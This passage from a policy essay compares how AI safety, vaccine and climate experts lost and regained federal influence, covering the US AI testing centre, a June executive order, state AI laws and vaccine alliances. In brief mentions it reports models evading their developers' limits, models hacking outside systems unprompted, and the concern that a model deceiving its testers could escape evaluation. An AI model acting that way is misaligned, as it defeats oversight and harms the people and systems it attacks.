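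In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass AI companies, while others expect the centre to gain attention and perhaps money. Both could happen, because testers who work near the president have a better chance of being heard, but no statute protects them if their results are unwelcome.

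### Whether safety researchers won the argument

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order as part of a turn toward caution, which he attributes to Mythos, evidence of models evading their developers' limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The accord is even stronger evidence for this view than the order. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he dropped loss of human control from the dangers it was supposed to study. Fifteen months later, the president asked companies to monitor their models' alignment and to keep them from breaking into computers unprompted. Safety researchers had been proposing such measures, along with outside audits, for years, over objections that the danger was speculative.

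But other people now run the policy. The NSA sets the threshold, the director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and the companies supervise themselves. A national security memorandum Trump signed on June 6 shows how the interests of security officials and safety researchers can differ. It requires thorough testing of military AI, which researchers would welcome, but it also lets agencies end contracts with suppliers who repeatedly act against the administration's policy. Klare connects that provision to Anthropic's attempt to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The risk of losing contracts makes it harder for a cautious company to set its own limits.

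Self-supervision gives safety researchers inside the companies a role, but not necessarily any power. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The four layers of control are supposed to prevent this by sending such warnings to the board. Whether they do will depend partly on whom the companies hire as auditors. An evaluation group from the safety field with the right to publish would have a role that no outside researcher had under Biden. If an auditor reports only to the board, its findings could stay unknown to everyone else, even if its work is careful.

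The events of 2026 therefore restored some of the researchers' ideas but little of their authority. This seems to be because officials alarmed about Mythos thought they had a hacking problem, and the government already employed thousands of people who understood hacking. In Haas's account, a shock leads leaders to seek advice, but that doesn't mean they will seek it from the people who predicted the shock.

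### Safety under the name of security

Some advocates would accept the bargain. Republicans who associated "safety" with censorship don't object to protecting banks and power grids, and Budd argued that the NSA and the AI centre could work together. Britain's institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and then did more work than before. If the name doesn't change how dangerous abilities are tested, little is lost by choosing the one that more senators will vote for.

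The test may change, though. The June order covers only hacking, so a model that helps someone make a biological virus, or deceives the people testing it, could fall below the threshold. Classification also prevents outside researchers from checking the government's methods and voters from learning that a model failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors because they don't depend on AI companies for money, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

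Libertarians have a related worry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", because an administration could use it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

Calling the subject "security" made voluntary testing acceptable to the administration, but it did not settle the older, harder question of whether the government may stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Trump postponed the May draft, which was entirely about cyberattacks, after hearing that it might lead to compulsory licensing. The June order stated that it did not authorize such licensing. Yet within weeks the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to force one company to withdraw two models.

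### Policy and experts in the other two cases

In public health, a court restored most of the childhood vaccine schedule but did not reinstate the experts Kennedy had dismissed from ACIP. The schedule can last for a while without a committee because most vaccines on it are decades old, but it becomes less useful with each new vaccine.

Climate scientists have regained real influence, along with their policies, whenever a Democrat became president, and lost both under the next Republican. AI safety differs from climate science and public health because its testing policy returned under the same president who had cancelled the earlier one.

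Courts and elections cannot easily restore public trust. In polls by KFF, a health research organization, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 47 percent in January 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from 64 percent in September 2025 to 55 percent in January 2026. Kennedy had said his changes were needed to restore public confidence, but only a little over four in ten Republicans trusted the agency's vaccine information in the January poll.

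Democrats' confidence in scientists in general remained high, so they apparently distinguished between scientists and an agency that Kennedy controlled. If a Democratic president chooses the next CDC director, that director might win back Democrats quickly but would still face the Republican distrust that existed before Kennedy arrived. Each party's voters could come to trust the agency only while their own side runs it, even though parents need vaccine advice that stays believable for longer than four years.

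### Where the displaced experts went

Many experts who lost federal influence found other places to work, mostly in state governments and professional societies. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and several northeastern states formed a similar group. The University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center started the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews evidence that medical societies can use for their own vaccine schedules. California later recruited as consultants Susan Monarez, the dismissed CDC director, and Debra Houry, a senior official who had resigned in protest.

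A recommendation from a medical society doesn't oblige an insurer to pay, so these groups also needed a replacement for federal law. California passed an act that uses the federal recommendations of January 1, 2025 as its baseline and lets the state's health department update them. The insurers' main trade association voluntarily promised that its members would cover, through the end of 2026, every vaccine on the federal list as of September 1, 2025. But the state could not replace the Vaccines for Children program, which buys vaccines from ACIP's list.

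Governors and climate scientists had built substitutes for federal climate work earlier. The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance in 2017, when Trump announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and about two dozen governors now belong. After the White House dismissed the researchers writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited researchers to publish their work in a joint collection, which the societies did not present as a replacement for the assessment. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired the scientist who had run the government's database of billion-dollar disasters and revived the database.

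States have much less power to limit emissions from cars. The Clean Air Act generally forbids them to set their own vehicle emission standards. California could set its own with federal permission, and other states could then adopt them, but in June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling the permissions for California's strictest rules. California is challenging the resolutions in court.

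In AI policy the main substitutes are the laws of California and New York. California requires large developers to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. These duties are binding, unlike anything in the September accord. But neither state has a testing team comparable to the federal centre's or access to classified information about what foreign hackers are doing.

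These substitutes keep people employed and methods in use, so a later federal government would have something to rebuild from. But most of the states involved are Democratic, and an expert who advises only Democratic governors may look more partisan to Republicans than one who worked for the federal government. Medical societies have less of this problem because their advice reaches patients through family doctors, whom people in both parties trust far more than any agency.

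### What brings influence back

A change of government is the fastest way to restore whatever depends on the president alone, but climate scientists have learned that what it restores is also the least likely to last.

A visible danger can change policy even without an election. The June order came only about eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos. Storms and heat waves have rarely had that effect on climate policy, probably because the dangers differ in kind as well as size. Mythos was a single product from a named company, it threatened banks immediately, and testing it would require some time from a handful of firms. Scientists cannot trace a flood to one company's product in the same way, and the remedy for warming affects what most people pay for energy. Solution aversion was therefore a smaller obstacle for AI, at least among voters.

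Dangers also fade from attention, and they don't always give more influence to the experts who deal with them. During COVID-19, health officials gained extraordinary powers within weeks, and how they used those powers later became a reason to take them away. AI safety researchers could face the same problem if the government adopted strict rules after an accident and the rules proved costly or mistaken.

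Legal mandates offer more lasting protection, as the pediatricians' lawsuit over the vaccine schedule showed, but the AI centre has no such mandate. Even a mandate doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment advised members of both parties on science from the 1970s until Republicans stopped its funding in 1995. Congress has not repealed the law that created the office, but it has not reopened.

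Members of Congress have proposed giving the AI centre a mandate. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its present duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the bill to authorize. In 2026 the centre had about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. A more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorize $100 million and have the centre license the organizations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

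Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, but somewhat better. The bill would help more by making the centre harder to abolish and making it easier to recruit staff. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to start again with Democrats in the majority and Trump still able to veto the new bill.
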